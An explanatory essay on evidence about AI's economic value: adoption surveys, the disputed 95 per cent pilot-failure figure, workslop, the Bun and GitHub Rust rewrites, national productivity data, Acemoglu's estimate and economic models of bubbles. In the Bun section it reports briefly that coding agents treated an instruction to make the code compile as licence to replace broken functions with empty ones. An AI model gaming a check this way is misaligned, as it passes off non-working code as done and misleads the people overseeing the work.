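For the NBER paper *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had had no impact on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The first version of the paper gave "over 80%" instead of nine in ten, so both figures are in circulation.

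"No impact" probably means no impact that the executive noticed. If a fifth of a firm's staff save 5 per cent of their time, the firm gains 1 per cent, which is hard to see in a business whose sales move by several per cent every year. Yotzov and colleagues report that the same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Employees expect it to add jobs. A productivity gain of 1.4 per cent would be useful, but it is only a forecast and is small compared with the results of the early trials.

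Surveys give very different estimates of how widely businesses use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a Census Bureau survey, estimates that 18 per cent of American firms used it around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys and reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

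| Who counts | Share using AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, each counted once | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| American firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| American workers | 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms of executives in four countries | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

These figures needn't contradict each other. If a town has nine shops of five people each and a bank with 55 employees, and only the bank uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms use it, but that bank employs 55 per cent of the workers. Workers also use chatbots without telling anyone, so the owner who fills in the survey form may not know.

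The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to the trend because it is nationally representative and repeats every two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that AI use ranged between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026. It was just over 21 per cent in the second quarter, according to TechInformed. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, with data up to August, shows use rising with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the survey question changed in November 2025, from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in any business function, so part of any jump at that point may come from the wording.

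This survey counts a firm that used a chatbot to write one letter in the past two weeks the same as a firm that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI. TechInformed also describes a working paper, "AI Expectations and Outcomes", in which early adopters' stated reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. How widely or quickly firms adopt AI is therefore weak evidence of whether it benefits them.

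### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots failed

In August 2025, newspapers around the world reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots had produced no return. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Aditya Challapally and three colleagues at NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops systems for connecting AI agents. The figure has since become one of the most quoted in the debate about whether AI is a bubble.

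Challapally and his colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these is a random sample of companies. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are only "directionally accurate" because they come from interviews rather than company accounts.

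The 95 per cent comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI:

| | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a particular business task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The headlines used only the bottom row, and misread it. Only 20 per cent of the organisations had piloted a specialised tool, and 5 per cent had succeeded with one. So a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 80 per cent that ran none did not fail. With general chatbots, four in five of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

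The report's definition of success was also quite demanding. A specialised tool counted as successful only if users or executives had described a marked and lasting effect on productivity, profit or both. Elsewhere the report mentions measurable results six months after the pilot. A tool that saved every accountant an hour a week would fail this test if nobody had measured the saving, and so would one that first produced a return in its second year. The report's summary describes the lack of a measured return as "zero return".

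Even if the report had measured what the headlines claimed, its sample was too small to support such a precise figure. Three successes among 52 randomly chosen organisations would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 16 per cent. That range also doesn't account for how people who attend industry conferences and agree to answer questions about AI may differ from other managers.

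NANDA also had an interest in the diagnosis. The report blamed failures largely on tools that don't learn or remember, and recommended connected agents that do, which is the sort of technology NANDA works on. That doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, and the broad impression that most firms had little to show for AI in 2025 agrees with what executives told Yotzov and his colleagues. Their survey is better evidence for that point, because it covered far more firms and they don't claim that companies wasted their money.

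### Workslop

AI can also save one worker time while creating more work for a colleague. In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University used the term "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. For example, a colleague who receives a polished five-page memo that doesn't answer the question has to work out what the sender meant or rewrite it.

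In a survey of 1,150 American office workers, about 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the past month. Each incident took them almost two hours to deal with on average. The researchers used salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

If an hour of work costs $50, $186 a month is equivalent to 3.7 hours of work, or about 2 per cent of a full-time job. Averaged over everyone, including the 60 per cent who received none, it is about 0.9 per cent. Workers in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey reported saving 1.4 per cent of their working time. If these figures are taken at face value, repairs would use up well over half of the time saved.

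Neither number is very reliable. Recipients of workslop were often guessing that AI had written it, and people readily remember colleagues who annoyed them. Offices also produced useless memos before 2022, so only the increase since then counts against AI. BetterUp also sells coaching to companies worried about this sort of problem. The work records that Chen and Stratton studied, in which reviewers sent back more code after firms adopted agents, are better evidence that some of the work moves to other people. Still, a firm that wants to know whether AI saves time has to include the people who receive the work, as the survey did.

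### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Surveys of chatbot users in 2024 give little idea of what AI agents can do now. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted Rust because its compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, rejects many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash.

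Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the work step by step:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. Agents added a list of how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory.
2. He tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest. For each piece of code, one wrote it, two others looked for faults and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw none of the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
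4. The agents worked through some 16,000 errors that the compiler found.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks, and repaired the program until it passed them all.

Sumner merged the new code into the project eleven days after starting. He had to supervise the agents closely throughout. At one point they were interfering with each other's work, and at another they took an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace broken functions with empty ones. He mostly dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

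The new version fixes 128 old faults and introduced 19 known new ones, all of which the team has repaired. Building the same project 2,000 times now uses 0.6 gigabytes of memory, down from 6.7. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed, which is a very good result for a change of this size.

The AI bill was about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and Willison (2026) points out that its staff don't pay for their tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand, which would have cost $750,000 if each engineer cost $250,000. But he also says they would never have done it by hand, so the difference of more than half a million dollars isn't a saving. The port is one of Cunningham and Whitfill's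 "Cadillac tasks", and its value is whatever fewer crashes and lower memory use are worth to Bun's owner and users, which could be more than $750,000 or much less.

### GitHub's rebuild

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, also used Copilot to rewrite the Copilot agent's underlying software in the programming language Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks, for roughly $120,000 in AI costs.

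GitHub advertised its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port, but teammates built the parts that connect it to other software and reviewed the work. No human read all of the new code. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version ran 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one in one configuration and 6 to 21 times as fast in another, which users have to switch on.

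The $120,000 leaves out salaries. An engineer who costs $300,000 a year would add about $84,000 over 14 and a half weeks, raising the bill by 70 per cent, and anyone else's time would add more. Even with one engineer's salary included, the total seems low for the result.

Toub's team replaced the old software bit by bit, whereas Sumner translated everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests in the migration. GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, although a rewrite used to mean a long freeze on improvements. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls that in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, but argues that AI has changed the economics. It lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies with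 large rewrites finished or under way.

### What two successes can tell us

These projects show that AI is good for more than drafting emails. Both programs are in use, and even one success would disprove the claim that AI can't do such work.

Two successes aren't enough to work out a success rate, though. If 50 teams attempt such a rewrite and five succeed, the five will write about it and most of the others won't. Anthropic and GitHub also sell AI coding tools, so they had more reason than most companies to attempt a rewrite, keep going and publish the result.

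The conditions were favourable too. A port starts from a program that already does what the new one should do, and a computer can compare the two. AI saves the most time on work like this, which would have taken people a very long time by hand but took relatively little time to instruct and check. Sumner also knew the code very well because he had written the first version himself. A company designing a new product has no finished version to check against, and may not know what it wants until customers have tried it. The two projects suggest that other translations with thorough tests are likely to go well, but they are much weaker evidence about work in which people have to judge the answer.

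### Signs that use will last

A pilot can continue for months because of enthusiasm, free credits or an order from management. Renewal is better evidence that a tool is useful, because the customer has used it and decided to pay for it again. But a cheap product only has to help a little to be worth renewing. A $30 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves 36 minutes a month for a worker who costs $50 an hour. A firm that renews it probably expects at least that much benefit, but the renewal doesn't show that the tool has transformed the business.

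Payment at full cost from an ordinary budget is more convincing evidence. A manager who could spend the same money on staff or equipment must think AI is the better buy, whereas a special innovation fund may have to be spent on AI whatever the results. Bun doesn't meet this test, since Anthropic supplied its own model, although it easily meets the test of lasting use.

Some companies limited their AI spending in 2026. Firms also limit spending on useful things such as travel, so these limits do not necessarily mean that the companies were disappointed. How teams respond to a limit is better evidence of the tool's value. Teams value the tool if they ask for more money and can say what they would do with it, but if they halve their use and no project suffers, the half they cut was worth little.

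What an employer counts also matters, because someone whose boss praises high token use can leave agents running all night on work that nobody needs. The seller earns as much from those tokens as from useful ones. Meta, the owner of Facebook, warned its staff in 2026 against using AI for its own sake, which suggests that managers there saw a risk of such waste. We can't tell from the warning how much of the use was wasteful, but it is a reason to judge AI's usefulness by finished work, such as problems resolved or software that customers rely on, rather than by token counts.

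Even when workers really do save time, it can go unused, and some reports in 2026 said this was happening. Twenty people who each save two hours a week free 40 hours between them, the equivalent of a full-time job, but none of them has enough spare time to take on another job. The employer gains only by rearranging the work so that the team serves more customers, does better work, stops working overtime or manages without replacing someone who leaves. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not detectably changed their hiring or total pay by the end of 2024, even though most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

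## National statistics: has productivity growth risen?

A productivity gain of 1 per cent is hard to see in one firm's accounts, but across the American economy it would be worth roughly $300 billion a year. Economists look for such gains in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and in total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the part of output growth not explained by extra labour or capital. Both have grown faster in the United States since 2019 than in the decade before. But part of the improvement came before ChatGPT was released, and AI's contribution so far may be too small to show up in national statistics.

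### The American and British figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It also rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives averages for earlier periods, and the bureau has since slightly revised its first estimates for 2025.

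| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Average productivity growth in recent years depends heavily on the starting date. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts growth at 2.1 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to early 2026, but at only 1.4 per cent a year from early 2021. Much of the gain therefore came in the first year of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT was released. Younger and less educated workers are more likely to lose their jobs in a recession, which raises the average output of those who remain.

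Productivity growth since the start of 2024 has been well above the 1.5 per cent of 2007–2019. But it was faster in 2024 than in 2025, when more people were using AI and the models were better.

Quarterly figures are much less reliable. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and many other outlets reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but in the previous four quarters the rate ranged from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent. Revisions can also be large. The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent, but by August the bureau had cut that to 1.6 per cent. It later raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

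Workers have received only part of the recent productivity gain. Their hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about half as fast as output per hour. Labour's share of business output fell to 53 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. More of the gain went to the owners of American businesses in general, most of which don't sell AI.

Britain's recent figures look similar. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour was 2.5 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because output rose by 2.0 per cent while hours worked fell by 0.5 per cent. Output per hour has grown by 8.8 per cent since 2019, or about 1.2 per cent a year, little more than half the American rate. Britain's statistics office has also just adopted a method that counts fewer hours than its old household survey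 did, which makes productivity growth look stronger than in earlier releases for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a given period, is the sum

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a data centre in Ohio for $10 billion. It spends $6 billion of that on imported chips and servers and $4 billion on American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP stays at its new level and the spending adds nothing to growth. If it then stops building, GDP falls by $4 billion. A construction boom therefore raises growth only while spending is increasing, and it does so whether or not the data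 centres prove useful.

Using AI affects output in the country where the user works. For example, an accountant in Ohio who finishes more tax returns per hour with a chatbot raises American productivity, even if the chatbot runs in a data centre in Norway.

Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent. Home building shrank as data centres crowded it out, and imports of chips and other AI-related goods surged. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton says that AI investment made a big contribution to GDP growth, but a more modest one after subtracting imports. He attributes most of the improvement on the previous quarter to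 companies' growing stocks of unsold goods.

The first estimate of GDP growth that quarter was 3.4 per cent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports the revised figure. The bureau calculated its 3.6 per cent productivity figure before that revision, so the productivity figure will probably rise too.

Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to American GDP growth in 2025, because so much of the equipment came from Taiwan and South Korea. He was talking about where companies buy their equipment, though people sometimes quote him as evidence that AI isn't useful. Imported chips can make American workers just as productive as domestic chips can.

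Building can also raise labour productivity by giving each worker more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Fortune (2026) compares it to a construction worker trading in a shovel for a mechanical excavator. The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits productivity growth approximately as follows:

growth in output per hour ≈ contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills + TFP growth

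| | Capital per hour | Skills | TFP | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2025, first estimate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, concludes that capital spending, including spending on AI, raised productivity more in 2025 than efficiency gains did. The difference was tiny, and it has probably disappeared now that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page puts TFP growth at 0.9 per cent. Capital's contribution also fell between 2024 and 2025, when a surge of AI equipment should have raised it. The 2025 capital figures are rough, though, because the bureau based them on six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, so they don't separate computers from other equipment.

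TFP is the better measure of whether AI pays for itself, because it accounts for the cost of the equipment. Data centres count as capital even when they are idle, so if companies build many that produce little, inputs grow faster than output and TFP growth slows.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, calculated how much AI should raise TFP over ten years. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a short formula:

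gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

A bakery shows why this works. If bookkeeping makes up 5 per cent of the bakery's costs and AI makes bookkeeping 20 per cent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 1 per cent. It can then produce the same bread with 1 per cent fewer resources. Acemoglu applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, using four inputs:

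1. AI can affect 19.9 per cent of tasks, weighted by pay. This comes from a 2023 study that rated which tasks language models could speed up.
2. Using AI will be worth the cost for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images.
3. AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27 per cent. This is the average of two early results: a 40 per cent time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing trial and a 14 per cent gain in the call-centre study.
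4. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4 per cent.

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 per cent of tasks, and

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years

That is about nine months of TFP growth at the 2025 rate. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53 per cent, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expects GDP to rise more than TFP, by roughly 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, depending on how much AI increases investment.

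### The same calculation with newer inputs

The second input now looks too low. Computer vision systems often need expensive custom development, while a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month. By November 2025, 41 per cent of American workers were already using generative AI for work. They don't use it for everything it could do, but assuming 41 per cent take-up over ten years seems cautious. That assumption raises the share of tasks affected from 4.6 to 8.2 per cent.

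The first input is also out of date, because it describes the models of 2023, before agents could carry out long projects. Nobody has measured how much the range of tasks has widened since then. If the first input has doubled to 40 per cent, the share affected becomes 16.4 per cent.

Evidence on the saving per task has changed less. A reasonable range runs from METR's tentative 18 per cent for its returning programmers to Noy and Zhang's 40 per cent. With labour's share of costs unchanged, those figures imply total cost savings of 9.6 and 21.3 per cent. The possible gains in TFP over ten years are:

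| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving of 9.6% | Cost saving of 14.4% | Cost saving of 21.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 8.2% (higher take-up) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 16.4% (higher take-up, twice the range) | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% |

The share of tasks affects the gain most. Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies the gain by 3.6, while going from the left column to the right multiplies it by 2.2. Evidence on how many tasks people will use AI for is therefore more useful here than trials of how much time it saves on a particular task.

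Workers' own estimates provide a rough check. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, reported time savings averaged 1.4 per cent of working hours across all American workers in November 2024. Multiplying this by labour's 53 per cent share of output gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent. If the reports were accurate and workers used all the saved time productively, the gain Acemoglu projected over ten years had already arrived two years after ChatGPT's release. The trials and workplace studies cast doubt on both conditions.

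In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but chose inputs from their own reading of the research. They got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's calculation covers savings on tasks that people already do. It doesn't include new kinds of work, although many of today's jobs did not exist a century ago. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could add to output, but argues that some, such as producing manipulative advertising, will be harmful, raising GDP while leaving people worse off.

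Faster research is probably a more important omission. More productive researchers can raise output growth for years, whereas a cheaper way of doing bookkeeping raises output once. If AI increased yearly TFP growth from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent by speeding up research, TFP would be about 2 per cent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, three times Acemoglu's estimate. But Anthropic's trial with social scientists suggests that better tools don't automatically make research faster.

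Changing the formula's inputs, as in the table's bottom row, answers the objection that models keep getting better. But the formula becomes less reliable as the changes get larger, because it assumes that the rest of the economy stays much the same. If AI made legal research almost free, for example, people would buy far more of it and law firms would reorganise.

The formula can also overestimate, because a 27 per cent saving for one worker may mean a smaller saving for the whole firm.

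### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had spent heavily on computers for years while productivity growth stayed low. It picked up in the second half of the 1990s and averaged 2.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, before falling back. Economists recognised the improvement only after it was well under way, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*

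*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for such delays. To get much out of a new technology, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and reorganise its departments. This work is an investment, since it costs money now and pays off later. National statistics mostly treat it as an ordinary expense, though, so they include the hours spent on it but not what those hours produce.

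Take an invented firm with 100 employees. For one year, five of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10 million | $9.5 million | $10.8 million |
| Value of the new procedures, which statisticians don't count | 0 | $0.5 million | 0 |
| Measured output per hour (before = 100) | 100 | 95 | 108 |
| Output per hour with the new procedures included | 100 | 100 | 108 |

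Measured productivity first dips and then rises above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J. In the later phase, measured growth in total factor productivity is too high because statisticians never recorded firms' new procedures as capital and so credit their benefits to efficiency.

The argument is reasonable, but supporters can use it to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the gains are still to come. It is useful only if it predicts something that a disappointing technology would not produce. If the J-curve applies, firms must be spending time on retraining and reorganisation. A firm that has only handed out chatbot subscriptions has made no hidden investment that could explain low productivity. Firms that have reorganised should also fall behind similar firms at first, then overtake them within a few years by enough to repay the cost. If the technology is a disappointment,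 they will not catch up.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) found something like this pattern among American manufacturers. Productivity fell after firms adopted AI, and early adopters that survived did better later. But the study mostly concerns older industrial uses of AI, and looking only at survivors leaves out firms whose investment failed.

Using the J-curve to argue that AI isn't a bubble is a problem because Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer the size of hidden investment partly from share prices. They reason that investors will pay more for a firm with valuable procedures that don't appear in its accounts. If AI shares are overpriced, this method would count the overpricing as hidden investment.

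### Who sees AI in the recent figures

Brynjolfsson thinks the rising part of the curve may have begun. He estimated in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and suggested that the country was starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI. He relied partly on an early estimate that GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The current estimate, which Brown reports, is 0.2 per cent, and the official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.1 per cent.

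That is still better than the previous decade, but the case for AI as the cause has weakened. If AI had begun to raise productivity in 2025, TFP growth should have risen that year, but it fell from 1.5 to 0.9 per cent. One bad year doesn't refute Brynjolfsson's explanation, since TFP growth often changes by that much for other reasons, but several more would make it hard to defend.

Goldman Sachs economists reported in March 2026 that they had found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the whole economy. They also found that companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks, such as customer support, reported a median productivity gain of around 30 per cent. Both findings can be right under Acemoglu's formula.

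Daly (2026), the president of the San Francisco Fed, writes in the bank's February letter, *The AI Moment?*, that AI's effect on productivity growth remains uncertain and that transformations take time. The letter is sometimes cited in support of the sceptical view, but it is more cautious than that. Daly wants policymakers to look for early signs in both the data and businesses. A later letter from the bank examines why labour productivity has grown strongly while the bank's own TFP index has grown only modestly. More capital per worker could explain the difference, and some of that capital may be for AI.

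The dispute is hard to settle because the likely effect is small. Even the highest figure in the table of newer inputs, 3.5 per cent over ten years, is only about 0.35 percentage points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered the level of output per hour by almost as much, 0.3 per cent, when it cut its growth rate for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8 to 1.6 per cent. A year or two of national data can't confirm or exclude a gain that small. The data are better evidence against claims of much larger gains. If AI were already adding two percentage points a year to the 1.5 per cent growth of 2007–2019, output per hour would be growing by about 3.5 per cent a year instead of 2.1.

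## Economic theory: how prices can rise above value

National statistics can't yet show whether AI will earn what investors expect, so AI share prices depend on forecasts and on what buyers think other buyers will pay. Economists have built several models in which a price rises above fundamental value, including some where investors are perfectly rational. In other models, a very high price is reasonable but still falls later. We can compare each model's assumptions with the AI boom.

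### Bubbles that rational investors would accept

In a *rational bubble*, buyers know that an asset costs more than its fundamental value, which is what its future income is worth today. They buy it because they expect to sell it at a price that gives them a normal return. For that to happen, the excess over fundamental value must grow at the required rate of return. For example, a share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $100 at a required return of 10 per cent. If it sells for $120, the $20 excess must grow by 10 per cent a year.

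| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental value | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Excess | $20 | $22 | $24.20 | $26.62 |
| Price | $120 | $122 | $124.20 | $126.62 |
| Dividend received | – | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Buyer's return that year | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose an asset worth $100 pays $10 a year, and investors require a 10 per cent return. A buyer who pays $120 earns that return by collecting the $10 and selling for $122 a year later. If the excess over value stayed at $20, the return would be only 8.3 per cent and nobody would pay $120. If buyers see a one in five chance each year that the excess will vanish, it has to grow faster while it lasts, reaching $27.50 after one year so that the average outcome is still $22.

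Such a bubble can't have a known end. If everyone knew the excess would vanish in year three, nobody would pay extra just before then, so nobody would pay extra the year before that, and so on back to today. The excess also can't outgrow the economy for ever. If it started at 5 per cent of GDP and grew by 10 per cent a year while the economy grew by 4 per cent, it would exceed GDP in a little over 50 years. Caballero, in *Bubbles and Speculation*, a 2026 lecture at MIT, shows that a rational bubble can keep its size relative to the economy only when savers have so few good places to put their money that the return on other investments is low. The bubble then makes people better off by giving them somewhere else to save.

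AI fits this model poorly. In the basic version, a bubble draws savings away from real investment, whereas AI companies are investing at record rates. Caballero notes that versions with limits on borrowing avoid this problem. In the model, nobody can make more of the bubble asset, but entrepreneurs can start new AI companies and existing ones can issue more shares. Buyers in the model also agree that the asset's income doesn't justify its price, and enthusiasts for AI shares don't usually defend them that way.

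### Borrowers who don't bear the losses

Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale (2000) showed how debt can push prices up. Suppose an asset has a one-in-four chance of being worth $200 and will otherwise be worth $40. Its average value is $80, and, leaving interest aside, a buyer who uses her own money and doesn't mind risk would pay no more than that. A buyer who borrows the whole price can pay $100 and still gain $25 on average, because he keeps the $100 profit if the asset succeeds and the lender takes the $60 loss if it fails. The lender loses $45 on average. The more uncertain the payoff, the further borrowers will bid above $80.

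The model assumes that lenders can't see what borrowers buy. A data centre is easy to see, so its lenders can demand higher interest or require the owner to risk some of its own money. Still, the model becomes more relevant as AI companies borrow more. Bernstein told Krugman that leverage had become an added worry since he first wrote about a possible bubble in October 2025, when the companies were paying for much of their spending out of cash flow.

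### When pessimists can't bet against a price

An investor who thinks a share costs too much can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. In 1977 Edward Miller explained why shares can become overpriced when investors can't do this. Suppose half of investors expect a share to be worth $120 next year and half expect $80, while on average it will be worth $100. The interest rate is zero, and investors want a discount of $5 for the risk of holding one share each. If everyone can trade freely, the pessimists' short sales offset the optimists' extra purchases, and the price is $95. If pessimists can't sell short, they stay out of the market. The optimists must then hold two shares each, for which they want a discount of $10, and the price is $110.

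Michael Harrison and David Kreps (1978) added the possibility of resale. In Caballero's simplified version of their model, some investors each year expect the next dividend to be higher than the last by a fraction Δ, with no growth on average after that. An optimist who meant to keep the share for ever would pay

a(1 + Δ) / r

where a is the latest dividend and r is the required return. But she knows that new optimists will arrive next year and expect another rise, so she can sell to them. The market price is therefore

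a(1 + Δ) / (r − Δ)

With a dividend of $5, a required return of 10 per cent and optimism of 5 per cent, the first formula gives $52.50 and the second gives $105. The share costs twice what even its most optimistic owner thinks the dividends are worth, although nobody's forecast of the next dividend is off by more than 5 per cent.

José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong (2003) attributed such disagreement to overconfidence. In their model, investors trust their own information too much, so different people become the optimists as news arrives, and shares keep changing hands. The model therefore predicts heavy trading alongside high prices.

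Investors certainly disagree about AI, but pessimists can bet against some companies more easily than others. Shares of large chip makers and cloud companies are usually easy to sell short, while private labs are almost impossible to bet against. If these models are right, overpricing should be worst among private labs and should shrink once they list their shares and short selling becomes easy. Even then, many pessimists will hesitate. Someone who sold $100 of Tesla shares short in 2017, when Furman called them a bubble, and never closed the bet would have lost about $2,000.

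### Riding a bubble

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier (2003) asked why informed traders don't end a bubble as soon as they spot it. In their model, over-enthusiastic buyers keep the price up until enough informed traders sell. The informed traders notice the overpricing one after another, and none knows how many others have noticed.

Suppose it takes 60 days for all of them to notice. The last one notices on day 60 but can't rule out being the first, so she thinks some of the others may not notice until day 120. By day 60 everybody knows that the price is too high, but not everybody knows that all the others know it too.

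In a simpler version that Caballero works through, a trader compares the gain from betting against the share with the cost of waiting for the fall. If the share is 30 per cent too high and the bet costs 1 per cent a month to maintain, she should place it only when the chance of a correction that month exceeds about 1 in 31. While the price is still rising quickly, she does better to stay invested than to sell early and miss the gains. Selling and then buying back can be worse. Isaac Newton made £3,500 by selling his South Sea shares in April 1720, then bought again and ended up losing £20,000.

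If this were happening in AI, some investors would privately think the shares cost too much but plan to sell just before everyone else. Public statements give only weak evidence of this. Bernstein says that AI is probably a bubble and that he has partially sold out, in that he owns no SpaceX shares. Furman owns a fund that aims to hold every company in the world. Neither describes a plan to sell just before a crash. Newspapers have also discussed an AI bubble for more than a year, so traders know that others have heard the idea, though they may not know how many believe it.

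### When one person's denial encourages another's

George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982) brought cognitive dissonance into economics. They assumed that people prefer some beliefs to others, have some choice over what they believe, and tend to keep the belief they choose. Their main example was workers in dangerous jobs. Suppose fear costs a worker the equivalent of $500 a year. If he persuades himself that the job is safe, he loses the fear but also skips safety equipment, which adds $300 a year to the expected cost of accidents. He is $200 a year better off believing that the job is safe. If skipping the equipment cost him $700, he would be better off recognizing that the job is dangerous.

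People should therefore deceive themselves most readily when being wrong does them little harm. A chatbot user who overrates OpenAI loses almost nothing, while an investor who does so can lose a lot of money. But users' opinions don't set OpenAI's share price, so the dissonance argument works only if denial can spread to the people whose decisions set it.

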